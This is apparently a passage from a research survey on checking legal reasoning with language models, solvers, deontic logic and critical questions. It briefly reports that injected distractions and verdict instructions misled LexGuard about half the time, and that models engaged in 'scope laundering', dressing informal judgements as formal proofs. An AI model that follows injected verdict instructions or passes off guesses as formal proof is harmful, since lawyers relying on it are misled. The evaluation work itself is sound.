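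H follows from P if the translator adds an assumption, A, that the agreement states the purpose of every disclosure: *disclosure purpose(u) → stated purpose(u)*. If not-H were true, some allowed use would fall outside the stated purposes. But by P, that use would serve the purpose of the disclosure, and so by A, it would serve a stated purpose. P, A and not-H therefore cannot all be true, which means that P and A entail H.

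An argumentation engine, unlike a solver, is designed to handle conflicting rules. Suppose one clause forbids all disclosure, another permits disclosure to affiliates, and the facts include a disclosure to an affiliate. An argumentation engine can treat the second clause as an exception that defeats the first. A solver treats both clauses as strict, so the formulas contradict each other. No situation satisfies them, so by the definition above they entail every statement. To avoid this, the translator has to write the exception into the first clause's conditions. Wang and colleagues also reject any translation whose premises contradict each other.

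### Sound statements that do not follow

Wang and colleagues took their questions from ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real confidentiality agreements. Its labels record how people interpret the contracts, so the researchers relabelled a sample by the strict definitions. They changed 109 labels, including 71 from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral. The paper reports a sample of 400, but its label totals add up to 500. Those totals imply that about 210 statements were originally labelled as entailments, and a third of them became neutral.

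The study's central finding is that many inferences lawyers would accept do not follow formally, because they depend on assumptions that the contract does not state. It can be hard to decide whether an inference needs such an assumption. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels and disagreed mostly about whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

As a result, a checker raises many false alarms about unsupported inferences. For example, one agreement covers all information, regardless of the way or form of its disclosure. The strict label for "Confidential Information may include verbally conveyed information" is neutral, because the inference relies on the assumption that speech is one of those ways or forms, which few lawyers would want flagged.

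Other neutral results are useful. In an example from the annotation guidelines, an agreement "may be terminated" with 30 days' notice. This does not entail that the company may terminate it, because the clause does not specify who has the right. If a memo's author overlooked this, the advice could be seriously wrong, yet the solver returns the same result as for the trivial gap about speech.

### Five models and three methods

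The researchers added some modified statements that supplied a missing assumption, which brought the test to 610 questions. They then compared three methods: having a model answer directly, having it translate the text into logic and work out the result itself, and having it translate the text but using Z3 to work out the result. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent.

| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons formally | Z3 solver |
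|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 48%. Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves performance, but only three of the five models did better when they reasoned formally than when they answered directly. Every model did worse when given the formal reasoning prompt and told to answer directly than when given the simple prompt.

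The solver's low scores come partly from code that would not run. All of Claude's translations ran, but 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still invalid after three repair attempts. The study appears to count these as errors. Excluding them, DeepSeek's score would be about 59%.

For a checker, the kinds of error matter more than overall accuracy. The next table shows how often the two main kinds occur, as percentages of all questions.

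| Model | Neutral statement accepted, direct | Neutral statement accepted, Z3 | Entailed statement called neutral, direct | Entailed statement called neutral, Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT | 17.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen | 25.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama | 30.4 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 27.3 |

With every model, the solver accepted fewer unsupported statements but missed more supported ones. Claude's figures look best, but its published solver errors add up to only 12% of questions, while its accuracy implies errors on 25.5%.

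The last column understates the false alarms a lawyer would see. It counts only cases where the solver missed a strict entailment, usually because the translation was incomplete. The warning about speech would count as a correct answer.

#### Answers that only look formal

When the models reasoned formally, they often gave entailment or contradiction as the answer where Z3 returned neutral for the same translation. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*, because an informal judgement appears to come from a formal test. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid translations lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

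A model's answer may be right even when its formulas don't prove it, since the model can fill a gap in the translation with common sense. This probably helps explain why the models' own formal reasoning was more accurate than the solver. But a lawyer who sees "entailed" beside a set of formulas will reasonably believe that the formulas prove the answer. A checker should therefore run the solver and display its result.

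#### Assumptions for a lawyer to approve

Wang and colleagues propose turning neutral results into questions for a lawyer. The solver would find the smallest set of added assumptions that would change the result, and the lawyer would accept or reject them. In the customer list example, the lawyer would see only the assumption that the agreement states the purpose of every disclosure, which is easy to check. This seems more useful than a bare warning, but the researchers have not tested it. The method also needs a way to generate sensible candidate assumptions, because any statement follows from a set of assumptions that includes it.

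Another approach is to add the assumptions before translation. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), which concerns traffic rules, has the model first describe the scene in ordinary language, including facts the text leaves implicit. This could prevent some false alarms, but it could also let the model repair a faulty argument without saying so. Wang and colleagues also asked their models to write out assumptions, and some translations contained obligations with no basis in the contract.

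Two other steps in their method could hide errors. The model first selects the clauses relevant to the statement, so it may leave out a clause that contains an exception. It then gives matching symbols to expressions it classifies as equivalent. If it matches two terms with different legal meanings, it introduces doctrinal conflation before the solver starts.

### Obligations, permissions and exceptions

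Ordinary logic does not distinguish between what a party must do and what it does. If a translator writes the duty to return documents as "the recipient returns all documents", then stating that the recipient kept one produces a contradiction instead of a breach of contract. *Defeasible deontic logic* avoids this problem and also allows for exceptions. Its rules look like the defeasible rules of ASPIC+, but they can also mark a statement as obligatory [O], permitted [P] or forbidden [F]. A *superiority relation* records which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

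Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, tested whether language models could translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into this logic. One provision lets a supplier close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after complying with certain other clauses. The part about consent needs two rules and a priority:

- c1: *complaint ⇒ [O] not close*
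- c2: *complaint, consent ⇒ [P] close*
- c2 takes priority over c1

To prove a conclusion, a program must find a rule for it whose conditions are met. It must also show that every rule for the opposite conclusion either has unmet conditions or is defeated by a stronger rule. Without consent, only c1 applies, so the supplier must keep the complaint open. With consent, both rules apply and c2 defeats c1, so the supplier may close it. This way of handling conflicting rules is much closer to ASPIC+ than to Z3's test.

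The models did not have to translate priorities between rules, because Horner and colleagues found few in the text. But the complaint rules need one. Horner and colleagues treat a general ban on closing complaints as adequate because the permission to close them already covers consent. Under the proof procedure they describe, however, the ban and the permission would block each other, so a person would have to add the priority for the exception to work.

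#### How well the models translated

Experts translated the test provisions into 52 rules. Working on one passage at a time, OpenAI's o3 wrote 57 rules, 36 of which fully matched an expert rule. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on other parts of the code wrote 45 rules, and 36 of those fully matched. Even these best results left 16 expert rules without a full match. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, made no mistakes in these tests about whether something was obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

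Some mismatches were harmless. The code requires suppliers to explain their priorities to customers who are unhappy with the timeframe or want urgent treatment. The experts' version covered only the first group, so when some models wrote rules for both, the extra rules counted as errors.

Inconsistent names are a more serious problem. Experts used the single symbol *resolvable15Days*, but models wrote *resolveIn15Days* in one passage and *resolvedBy15Days* in another. An engine treats these names as unrelated, so it cannot connect the rules and may wrongly report that an inference is unsupported. When the researchers gave the models a list of earlier symbols to reuse, the models used them more often, but also in places where they did not belong. This remedy for false alarms could therefore cause the opposite error, doctrinal conflation, in which two concepts share one symbol.

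References between clauses failed for a similar reason. A model wrote a symbol for compliance with clause 8.2.1(c) but no rule that could establish it, so the permission to close a complaint on that ground could never apply.

Experts can translate the same law differently, so their translations don't provide a fixed standard either. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. When they worked independently, only about 3% of their rules had the same meaning. After they agreed on a list of terms, between 26% and 53% did.

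### Prosecution and defence agents with a solver

Criminal statutes suit a solver better than many contracts, because they list the elements of each offence. LexGuard, a system that Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, tested on Chinese cases, predicts which provisions apply and what sentence follows. It works in four steps:

1. Before any case arrives, a language model helps translate the statutes and judicial interpretations into formulas. Automatic checks look for badly formed, contradictory or overly broad rules, and test whether known cases trigger the expected provisions.
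2. A prosecution agent extracts facts that support liability, while a defence agent looks for missing elements, exceptions and other interpretations. Each agent links its facts to passages in the case and proposes statutes.
3. Z3 tests whether the facts meet the conditions of the proposed statutes. If several statutes apply, priority rules choose between them.
4. If the two sides' facts or statutes conflict, Z3 identifies a group of formulas that cannot all be true. The system then re-examines the facts or revises the formulas, and tries again.

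The defence agent can help the system find a missing defeater in the facts, such as self-defence, as long as the encoded statutes contain the matching exception.

Step 3 needs careful encoding, because a formula can be satisfiable without being proved. If the facts do not mention intent, a formula that requires intent can still be satisfiable, so the statute could count as satisfied without any evidence of intent. The encoding has to treat an unproved element as absent.

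Step 4 would be risky in a checker because revising the facts until the formulas are consistent could hide a real dispute between the two sides. Revising an argument graph until its main claim stands carries the same risk.

LexGuard uses GPT-5.2. On one set of cases, 81.0% of the specific provisions LexGuard selected were correct, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.2 alone. LexGuard found slightly fewer of the provisions that applied, 77.1% compared with 81.1%. The solver seems to help mainly by rejecting statutes whose conditions the facts do not meet.

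Chen and colleagues also tested groups of similar offences, such as theft and fraud or robbery and extortion. This comes fairly close to testing for doctrinal conflation, but it measures whether a system picks the right offence, not whether it merges two legal tests in one argument. LexGuard selected exactly the right statutes in 88.71% of the relevant cases, compared with 58.57% for GPT-5.2. LexGuard omitted a correct statute in 9.68%, compared with 39.39% for GPT-5.2.

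The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because LexGuard and GPT-5.2 may not have been tested on the same cases. LexGuard's percentages are consistent with 55 correct answers out of 62, and GPT-5.2's with 229 out of 391.

LexGuard was also easy to mislead. Attacks that added distractions, such as irrelevant expert opinions or instructions to reach a certain verdict, succeeded 49.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% against GPT-5.2.

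### Tax law: reasoning or translating

People can write the rules themselves, which leaves less work for the language model. Researchers have done this since at least 1986, when Sergot and colleagues translated the British Nationality Act into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. As *Confidently Wrong* (2026) explains, their version used *negation as failure*, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. This makes exceptions easy to write, because a rule can apply "unless excluded" and holds until the program proves an exclusion. But if the translator leaves out the fact behind an exception, Prolog gives a definite wrong answer where Z3 might have returned neutral.

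*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of answering questions about US tax law. In the first, a model received the statutes and answered directly. In the second, the model translated only the facts of the case into Prolog, and a program combined them with rules people had coded by hand. Some questions asked for an amount of tax, and others asked whether a statement followed from the case and the statutes. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the twelve models.

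| Model | Tax amount, direct | Tax amount, Prolog | Statement, direct | Statement, Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.25 | 87.50 | 94.85 | 86.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.29 | 83.33 | 93.75 | 85.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.92 | 87.50 | 89.71 | 85.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.79 | 83.30 | 93.01 | 84.90 |
| GPT-4o | 10.42 | 82.30 | 83.46 | 82.00 |

Translation was better for calculating tax, especially with weaker models, but direct answers were better for judging statements. But some models may have seen the questions in training. When the researchers mixed original questions with reworded copies, Gemini 3 Pro usually picked out the original, and its contamination score was at least 90.5%.

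The researchers therefore changed numbers in the cases and statutes. On statements that required calculation, changing both lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 98% to 73% when it answered directly, while its accuracy with Prolog stayed at 95%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99% to 75% when it answered directly and stayed at 98% with Prolog.

Memorisation is a plausible cause of the drop, but the wrong amounts in these new questions also differed from the right ones by only about 1% to 5%, which may have made them harder to reject. The comparison also favours Prolog when the law changes, because the direct method requires the model to read and apply the new statute, while the Prolog program receives the new rules already correctly coded.

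Questions that required no calculation, such as whether someone was a dependant, were the most like those in a legal memo. All twelve models scored higher on these when they answered directly (83% to 92%) than when they used Prolog (76% to 81%). Translating into Prolog worked better when a question required calculation.

A solver can also reduce wrong answers by leaving some cases unanswered. In earlier experiments that Kordjamshidi and colleagues report, GPT-5 calculated the right tax in 76% of cases and a wrong amount in the other 24%. With correct rules and a check on the code, it gave the right amount in 50%, a wrong amount in 2%, and no answer in the other 48%. A firm that could send the unanswered cases to a person might prefer the second system.

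### Translating a contract once

Businesses apply some contracts thousands of times, so it can be worth translating them carefully in advance. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) describe a commercial system from their company, Delos AI. A language model translates each contract once into a graph of conditions, price brackets and formulas, and legal engineers review the result. For each invoice or claim, a smaller model chooses the relevant clauses and supplies the facts, and an ordinary program computes the answer.

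The company tested the system on 400 synthetic events under four real contracts. The system got 99.5% right, while the best model that reread the contract each time, GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning, got 82.8%. The difference was largest for a transport contract with 76 branches and price brackets, where the scores were 98% and 46%. The models rarely made arithmetic mistakes. Most of their errors came from using the wrong variable, such as applying one weight category's rate to a shipment in another.

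These results provide little evidence about disputed law. The system cannot handle defeasible reasoning or standards such as "reasonable care", and the contracts were ones the company already processed for customers. Human review is essential, because a mistake in the translation affects every later transaction until someone corrects it.

### What a lawyer has to encode first

The systems differ most in how much legal work they require before the first check.

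| System | Who writes the rules | What a lawyer supplies beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, contract clauses | A model, for each question | Nothing, but someone must judge the missing assumptions afterwards |
| Horner and colleagues, telecommunications code | A model | Consistent terms, priorities and a review of the rules |
| Chen and colleagues, criminal statutes | A model, with automatic checks | Known cases with the right statutes, for testing the rules |
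| Kordjamshidi and colleagues, tax statutes | People | All the rules |
| Sójka and Kowalczyk, commercial contracts | A model, once per contract | A review of the whole translation |

Less preparation usually means more doubt about the result. If a model translates a clause afresh for each question, it may make the same mistake as the memo it is checking. Rules that people coded beforehand do not depend on the memo, but according to Horner and colleagues, an experienced coder can translate only four or five pages a day. That effort may be worthwhile for a tax code, but hardly for a contract that one client will ask about once.

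None of these systems takes its rules from precedents. They could not have checked the parking charge memo using only a contract or statute, because the legitimate interest exception comes from a judgment.

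## Using critical questions to look for missing exceptions

A rule store can reveal only the exceptions that somebody has put into it. Critical questions offer another way to find missing exceptions, because a reader can ask whether an exception exists without knowing the answer. Each argument scheme has its own questions, so a lawyer who recognises the scheme behind a memo's argument has a checklist of what the memo may have left out. The standard catalogue, which Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno published in 2008, contains about sixty schemes.

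### A checklist for arguments from precedent

Suppose a court held a hotel liable for a suitcase stolen from a guest's room. A memo argues that a hostel must therefore pay for a suitcase stolen from its dormitory. The argument fits the catalogue's basic scheme for argument from analogy, in which C1 is the precedent, C2 is the current case and A is the disputed conclusion:

- Similarity premise: C1 is generally similar to C2.
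- Base premise: A is true in C1.
- Conclusion: A is true in C2.

The table gives the scheme's three critical questions, with an invented answer to each and the attack that answer would make.

| Critical question | A damaging answer | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Do C1 and C2 differ in ways that weaken the similarity? | The hostel gave its guests lockers, and the hotel did not | Undercut |
| Is A the right conclusion in C1? | A higher court reversed the hotel decision | Undermining |
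| Is there another case, C3, that is similar to C1 but calls for a different conclusion? | A court held that a campsite was not liable for a stolen bag | Rebuttal or undercut |

The type of attack can depend on the wording of the premises. If the base premise is only that the first court held the hotel liable, a reversal leaves that premise true but undercuts the step from that decision to the hostel's liability. The campsite case rebuts the memo's argument if it also resembles the hostel case, because a lawyer can then use it to argue that the hostel is not liable. If it resembles only the hotel case, it undercuts the argument by suggesting that similarity to the hotel case does not settle who is liable.

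Stevens (2016) describes judges as testing arguments from precedent with critical questions. If they can answer all the questions, they must follow the precedent. Otherwise, it does not apply or they have to distinguish it.

The questions are broad, so they can help a lawyer decide where to look for an exception, but they don't identify it. None of the three mentions legislation, and a lawyer could work through them without thinking of a statute that limits what hostels owe their guests. A different scheme might prompt the lawyer to look for one, but as Prajescu and Confalonieri point out, identifying the right scheme is itself a problem. In the parking charge case, asking whether a sum that is not a pre-estimate of loss is always a penalty would have pointed towards the legitimate-interest exception, but someone would still have had to find the judgment.

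Only an answer to a critical question can attack the analogy, and someone has to support that answer. If a checker entered the unanswered questions themselves into the framework as arguments against the analogy, nothing would attack them, so F(∅) would contain them and the engine would reject every argument from precedent, good or bad.

### Who has to supply the answer

Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument*, discuss a medical examiner who testifies that tissue from a crime scene matches a suspect's DNA. Asking whether she has evidence for this can damage the argument by itself, because the side relying on her has to reply, but questioning her honesty does little until the questioner produces some sign of bias or dishonesty.

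They compare two ways to build this difference into a program, one by Bart Verheij and the other by Gordon. Verheij gives critical questions four roles. Some merely ask whether the scheme's premises are true, and Verheij leaves these out because every argument needs true premises anyway. Some point to other arguments for or against the conclusion, which the program treats as separate arguments. The remaining questions concern either conditions for using the scheme or exceptions to it. In the notation of ASPIC+, they could look like this:

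- Condition: *expert, testifies to match, has evidence ⇒ match*
- Exception: *dishonest ⇒ not r*, where r is the name of the rule above

A condition is an extra premise that the argument needs from the start. An exception undercuts the argument only if someone establishes it. Gordon's model treats exceptions similarly but replaces conditions with *presumptions*, which hold until someone disputes them. Carneades later used the same division.

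| How the program treats the question | Result if nobody raises it | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Condition (Verheij) | The argument fails | The side making the argument must prove the condition |
| Presumption (Gordon) | The argument stands | The same side must prove it, but only after a challenge |
| Exception (both) | The argument stands | The opponent must prove the exception |

A memo that relies on the examiner without mentioning her evidence therefore fails the check if having evidence is treated as a condition, but passes if it is treated as a presumption.

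The models also differ in how much proof an exception needs. Walton and Gordon illustrate this issue with a man who fell on a dark stairway and sued the building's owner. The owner claims to have mailed him a letter warning that the lights were broken. The law presumes that a properly mailed letter arrived, but suppose the man testifies that he checks his mail every day and never received it. Under one theory, any evidence against a presumption defeats it, so his testimony could be enough. Under another, he must show it is more likely than not that the letter never arrived.

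Verheij's model incorporates the first theory, since even a weak argument for an exception can defeat the original argument. Gordon's model lets the user choose a proof standard for each issue, an approach Walton and Gordon consider legally more adequate. The user still has to find out which standard the law requires.

Arguments from precedent may not deserve any presumption in their favor. Larson studied a type of argument in American judicial opinions that classifies a case by reference to a precedent, and found that a minimally well-formed argument of this type does not shift any conventional burden to those who doubt it. A checker should therefore be wary of accepting a memo's analogy merely because nobody has objected.

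A lawyer reviewing a memo needs to know about likely exceptions, even those the other side would have to prove. The engine should use the burden of proof to determine whether to accept the conclusion, but it should show the lawyer the critical question regardless of who bears that burden.

### Questions from templates and from models

A person can produce critical questions by filling in the catalogue's templates, or a language model can write them directly from the text. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) compared the two methods on 21 passages from US political debates and the BBC radio programme *Moral Maze*. The templates produced 129 questions. Two small models, Llama-2-13B and Zephyr-13B, produced 495, but only 137 of these (28%) were relevant and could weaken one of the arguments that earlier annotators had marked. Some of the rejected questions may have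 been good questions about arguments the annotators had missed.

The two methods tended to produce different kinds of question. The table shows four of the eight kinds. A model's question counts once for each argument it could challenge, so the total exceeds 137.

| Kind of question | From templates | Valid questions from models | Matches between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a claim | 31 | 55 | 17 |
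| Link between premises and conclusion | 35 | 43 | 10 |
| Definition of a term | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Possible exception | 23 | 7 | 5 |
| All eight kinds | 129 | 207 | 52 |

The row on exceptions is the most discouraging for finding missing defeaters. The models' questions matched at most five of the 23 exception questions from the templates, and only two of their own exception questions were new. However, both models are now very old, and the prompts asked for critical questions in general. Asking specifically for exceptions would probably have produced more of them.

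The questions about definitions could help with doctrinal conflation, which the templates do not target. In the manslaughter memo, for example, asking what "burden" means in each sentence could expose the confusion.

When the prompt included a definition of critical questions, the share of relevant questions fell from 68% to 29% for Zephyr and from 81% to 71% for Llama. A third of Zephyr's questions were then so general that they could apply to any argument, such as "What assumptions is the argument making?" In a legal checker, that question would technically cover every missing exception, but it would not help a reader identify which one a memo had missed.

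### The 2025 shared task

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) describes a larger test built from 220 passages on subjects such as politics and airline policy. Journalists who specialise in misinformation labelled nearly 5,000 questions about the passages as useful, unhelpful or invalid. A question is useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. Two annotators reached only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.54.

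Thirteen teams then competed to generate the best questions, as Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*. Each system wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages, and its score was the percentage of useful ones. A program gave each new question the label of the most similar existing question. If none was similar enough, people judged the question, but only for each team's best entry.

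The winning team, ELLIS Alicante, scored 67.6%, or 69 useful questions out of 102. The runner-up had 64, a difference that could be due to chance, and the better of the organisers' two simple baselines had 54. The program labelled 51 of the winner's questions as useful. Human markers identified the other 18, which were too different from the existing questions for the program to label. A legal test would need the same human marking, because the most valuable question may concern an exception that nobody has listed.

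Three of the top four teams used argument schemes in their prompts, although other teams found that schemes made no difference or made the questions repetitive. Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, tested the effect with two small models, one to write candidate questions and one to choose the best three. Under automatic marking, 57.7% of the chosen questions were useful when the prompts left out schemes, 56.5% when they included them, and 62.4% when the candidates came from both kinds of prompt. The combined version also had more candidates to choose from, which may explain part of its lead.

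Choosing among the candidate questions was the bigger problem. In another experiment, the system wrote eight questions per passage. Three questions chosen at random were useful 55.9% of the time, and three chosen by the second model were useful 59.3% of the time. A selector that knew the labels could have reached 93.5%. Models also did poorly when Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked them to label questions as useful or not. No model's kappa with the human labels exceeded 0.1. A legal checker might therefore work better if it showed a lawyer all eight questions instead of letting a model discard five.

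Favero and colleagues also told the selecting model to treat repeated questions as important. This improved the scores, but it could be a bad rule for finding exceptions, because an obscure exception is likely to come up only once among the candidate questions, if at all.

Some systems wrote questions based on invented facts. In one passage, Hillary Clinton claims that she did not support a trade agreement once its terms were clear. She does not name the agreement, and many systems made up which one she meant. A similar mistake in a legal checker could send a lawyer looking for an exception to a contract clause that the checker made up.

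The organisers found that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Three of the top four teams used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, so a current model might score much higher.

### Asking a model to answer the questions

More recent work uses critical questions to test arguments that models write. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clear answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scheme behind each response and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. The model that wrote the response then answered them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both among the nine models tested, scored whether the answers were believable, relevant and sufficient.

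Of the scored defences, 18.2% failed on at least one measure. The rate was 1.0% for GPT-5.4 and 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models lost points more often for weakening their claims when questioned than for contradicting themselves or abandoning their position, both of which were rare. Weakening a claim could be the right response in a legal memo, since a writer who learns of an exception should narrow the conclusion. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish justified narrowing from evasion.

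A good score would not show that a model had answered a legal question correctly, because the model could give a believable and relevant explanation of why no exception applies when one does. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, has a related weakness. It bases part of an argument's score on the share of applicable critical questions that have answers. An argument with answers to five out of six would do well on this measure even if the sixth concerned the exception that defeats it.

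Prompting a model to look harder for exceptions can also make it apply them wrongly. *Confidently Wrong*, published by a company that sells a rule engine, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 68 scenarios under an invented law on spacecraft certification. The prompt contained all the rules, including exceptions to exceptions. The model got 61 right, and in the other seven it rejected an applicant who qualified. A revised prompt that stressed checking each exemption separately reduced these wrongful rejections to four, but the model then approved 20 applicants who did not qualify, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

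Most of the original seven errors had disappeared a month later, although the model's name had not changed, so the exact figures matter little. The side effect is still a good reason to keep searching for exceptions separate from deciding whether they apply. A model can suggest the question, but a lawyer needs to find the authority and the facts before an engine treats the exception as established.

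### How to measure whether the questions find exceptions

No published test appears to measure how many missing legal exceptions critical questions reveal. The 2025 task used no legal text, and its score measured how many of a system's questions were useful, not how many weaknesses the system missed. A system could get full marks for three useful questions about a passage and still overlook the objection that defeats the passage's main argument. ArgGYM's defeat diagnosis task does penalise omissions, but each problem already contains all the defeaters. Calvo Figueras and Agerri's 2024 paper lists a collection of 545 legal arguments labelled by scheme. That collection could help test whether models recognise schemes, but a test of missing exceptions would also need a record of what each argument left out.

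Researchers could build one from decided cases in which a court rejected an argument because of an exception. For each case, a lawyer would write a memo that makes the losing argument and omits the exception. The main score would be recall:

recall = memos whose missing exception the questions helped someone find / all memos with a missing exception

Judging whether a question "raises" an exception would be difficult, because a question as general as "Does any exception apply?" covers all of them. A fairer method would be to give the memo and the questions to lawyers who do not know the case, allow them a fixed time for research, and record whether they find the exception. The judgments should be too recent to have been in the model's training data.

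The test would also need sound memos, to measure how much time lawyers waste on exceptions that do not apply. A second group of lawyers should research the same memos without the questions. If they found as many exceptions in the same time, the checklist would have given the first group more to read without helping them.

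## Letting an argumentation engine decide which claims stand

Several systems use a formal component to decide whether an objection raised by a critical question defeats an argument. A language model writes the arguments on both sides, and a fixed procedure computes the outcome. The model still controls much of what the outcome depends on, even though it no longer gives the verdict.

### Weighing the arguments on each side

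Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, describe a method called ArgLLMs for deciding whether a claim is true. It works in four steps:

1. The input is a claim, sometimes with background facts that the system assumes are true.
2. A model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or answers "N/A" if it sees no valid argument. A deeper version repeats this for each of the two arguments, giving six in total.
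3. The model rates how compelling each argument is, which gives the argument a weight from 0 to 1. The claim itself gets a starting score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate.
4. A formula called DF-QuAD combines the weights into a final score for the claim. The output is "true" if this score is above 0.5, and the arguments and weights serve as the explanation.

Let *v* be the claim's starting score. If the supporting arguments have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, their combined strength is

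s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

The combined strength of the attacking arguments, *a*, has the same form, and a side with no arguments has strength 0. The final score is:

- *v* + (1 − *v*)(*s* − *a*) if the supporting side is stronger
- *v* − *v*(*a* − *s*) if the attacking side is stronger
- *v* if the two sides are equal

In the deeper version, the formula first computes each argument's strength from the replies to it, then uses those strengths to score the claim.

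The parking charge case shows how this affects a legal exception. The claim is that the £85 charge is a penalty. The supporting argument, that the charge is not a genuine pre-estimate of loss, has a weight of 0.8. The attacking argument is that the charge protects a legitimate interest. The weights are invented for illustration.

| Starting score | What the exception attacks | Weight of the exception | Final score | Output |
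|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The claim | 0.6 | 0.60 | Penalty |
| 0.5 | The claim | 0.9 | 0.45 | Not a penalty |
| 0.9 | The claim | 0.9 | 0.81 | Penalty |
| 0.9 | The claim | 1.0 | 0.72 | Penalty |
| 0.5 | The supporting argument | 0.9 | 0.54 | Penalty |

With a neutral start and one argument on each side, the output depends only on which argument has the higher weight. The formula then adds nothing to directly comparing the model's two numbers.

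A claim with a high starting score can stand even against an exception that the model scores as certain. This could easily happen with the parking charge, because a model trained on a century of decisions applying the old test might give a high starting score to the claim that the charge was a penalty.

The last row is closest to the undercut in ASPIC+, where the exception blocks the step from the old test to *penalty*. In this row, the exception instead reduces the strength of the supporting argument from 0.8 to 0.08. Nothing attacks the claim directly, so even a strength of 0.08 raises its score above 0.5, and the output is wrong.

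Repetition can also change the result. If the model in the first row generated the exception twice in different words, each time with a weight of 0.6, the combined attack would be 0.84. The score would fall to 0.48 and the output would change to "not a penalty". In Dung's framework, adding an exact duplicate of an argument does not change which other arguments the grounded extension accepts.

### What the arguments added to accuracy

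Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half true and half false. One set covered common misconceptions, another required several steps of reasoning, and the third came from medical exam questions and included the facts of each case. None covered law, although Freedman and colleagues mention legal decisions as a possible use.

The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models, with one argument on each side. For the "confidence" column, the model only had to state its confidence that the claim was true.

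| Claims and model | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Confidence | ArgLLMs, neutral start | ArgLLMs, estimated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, Mixtral | 77 | 76 | 77 | 72 | 81 |
| Misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| Several steps, GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 74 | 66 | 74 |
| Medical, GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 71 | 62 | 71 |
| Medical, GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 82 | 74 | 83 |

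Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as step-by-step reasoning and also provide an explanation that determines the answer. But most of the accuracy seems to come from the starting score. With a neutral starting score, ArgLLMs did worse than a direct answer in 21 of the 22 published comparisons. With an estimated starting score, their accuracy was always within four percentage points of using the model's confidence alone, and the average gain was about 0.3 points.

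The paper's opening example fits this pattern. Mixtral wrongly denied that Spain had once banned Kepler's works, both when answering directly and when reasoning step by step. ArgLLMs gave the right answer with a score of 0.75, from a supporting weight of 0.85 and an attacking weight of 0.70. The starting score must have been about 0.71 under the formula, so the model's own estimate already leaned towards "true". With a neutral starting score, the same arguments would have produced only 0.575.

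The deeper version adds a second layer that allows replies to objections. With an estimated starting weight, adding this layer lowered accuracy in 12 of the 22 comparisons and raised it in only four, although a version that allows replies might seem better suited to law. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may write better replies and assign better weights. Freedman and colleagues also found that accuracy varied considerably with the wording of the prompts, so a lawyer could not treat a weight of 0.7 as a stable property of an argument.

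The cut-off of 0.5 has no special legal meaning. Freedman and colleagues chose it because it suited the task, and they did not tune it. The final score is not a probability, so a cut-off of 0.5 does not apply the civil standard of proof, and raising it to 0.9 would not require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### Leaving conflicts to ASPIC+

LLM-ASPIC+, which Fang and colleagues published in 2026, takes a different approach. According to Deveci and colleagues, a language model first does the "grounding and reasoning", and an ASPIC+ component then resolves the conflicts. Grounding usually means matching general rules to the particular people and events in a text. The same survey of related work lists MQArgEng, an earlier system that Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons described in 2024. It also gives a language model's pipeline a formal method for deciding which arguments to accept.

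The model would read the parking memo and the relevant law, then write out the premises and rules, including the exception for a legitimate interest. The ASPIC+ component would then compute that *penalty* does not stand. The exception would not need a weight, because it undercuts the memo's argument.

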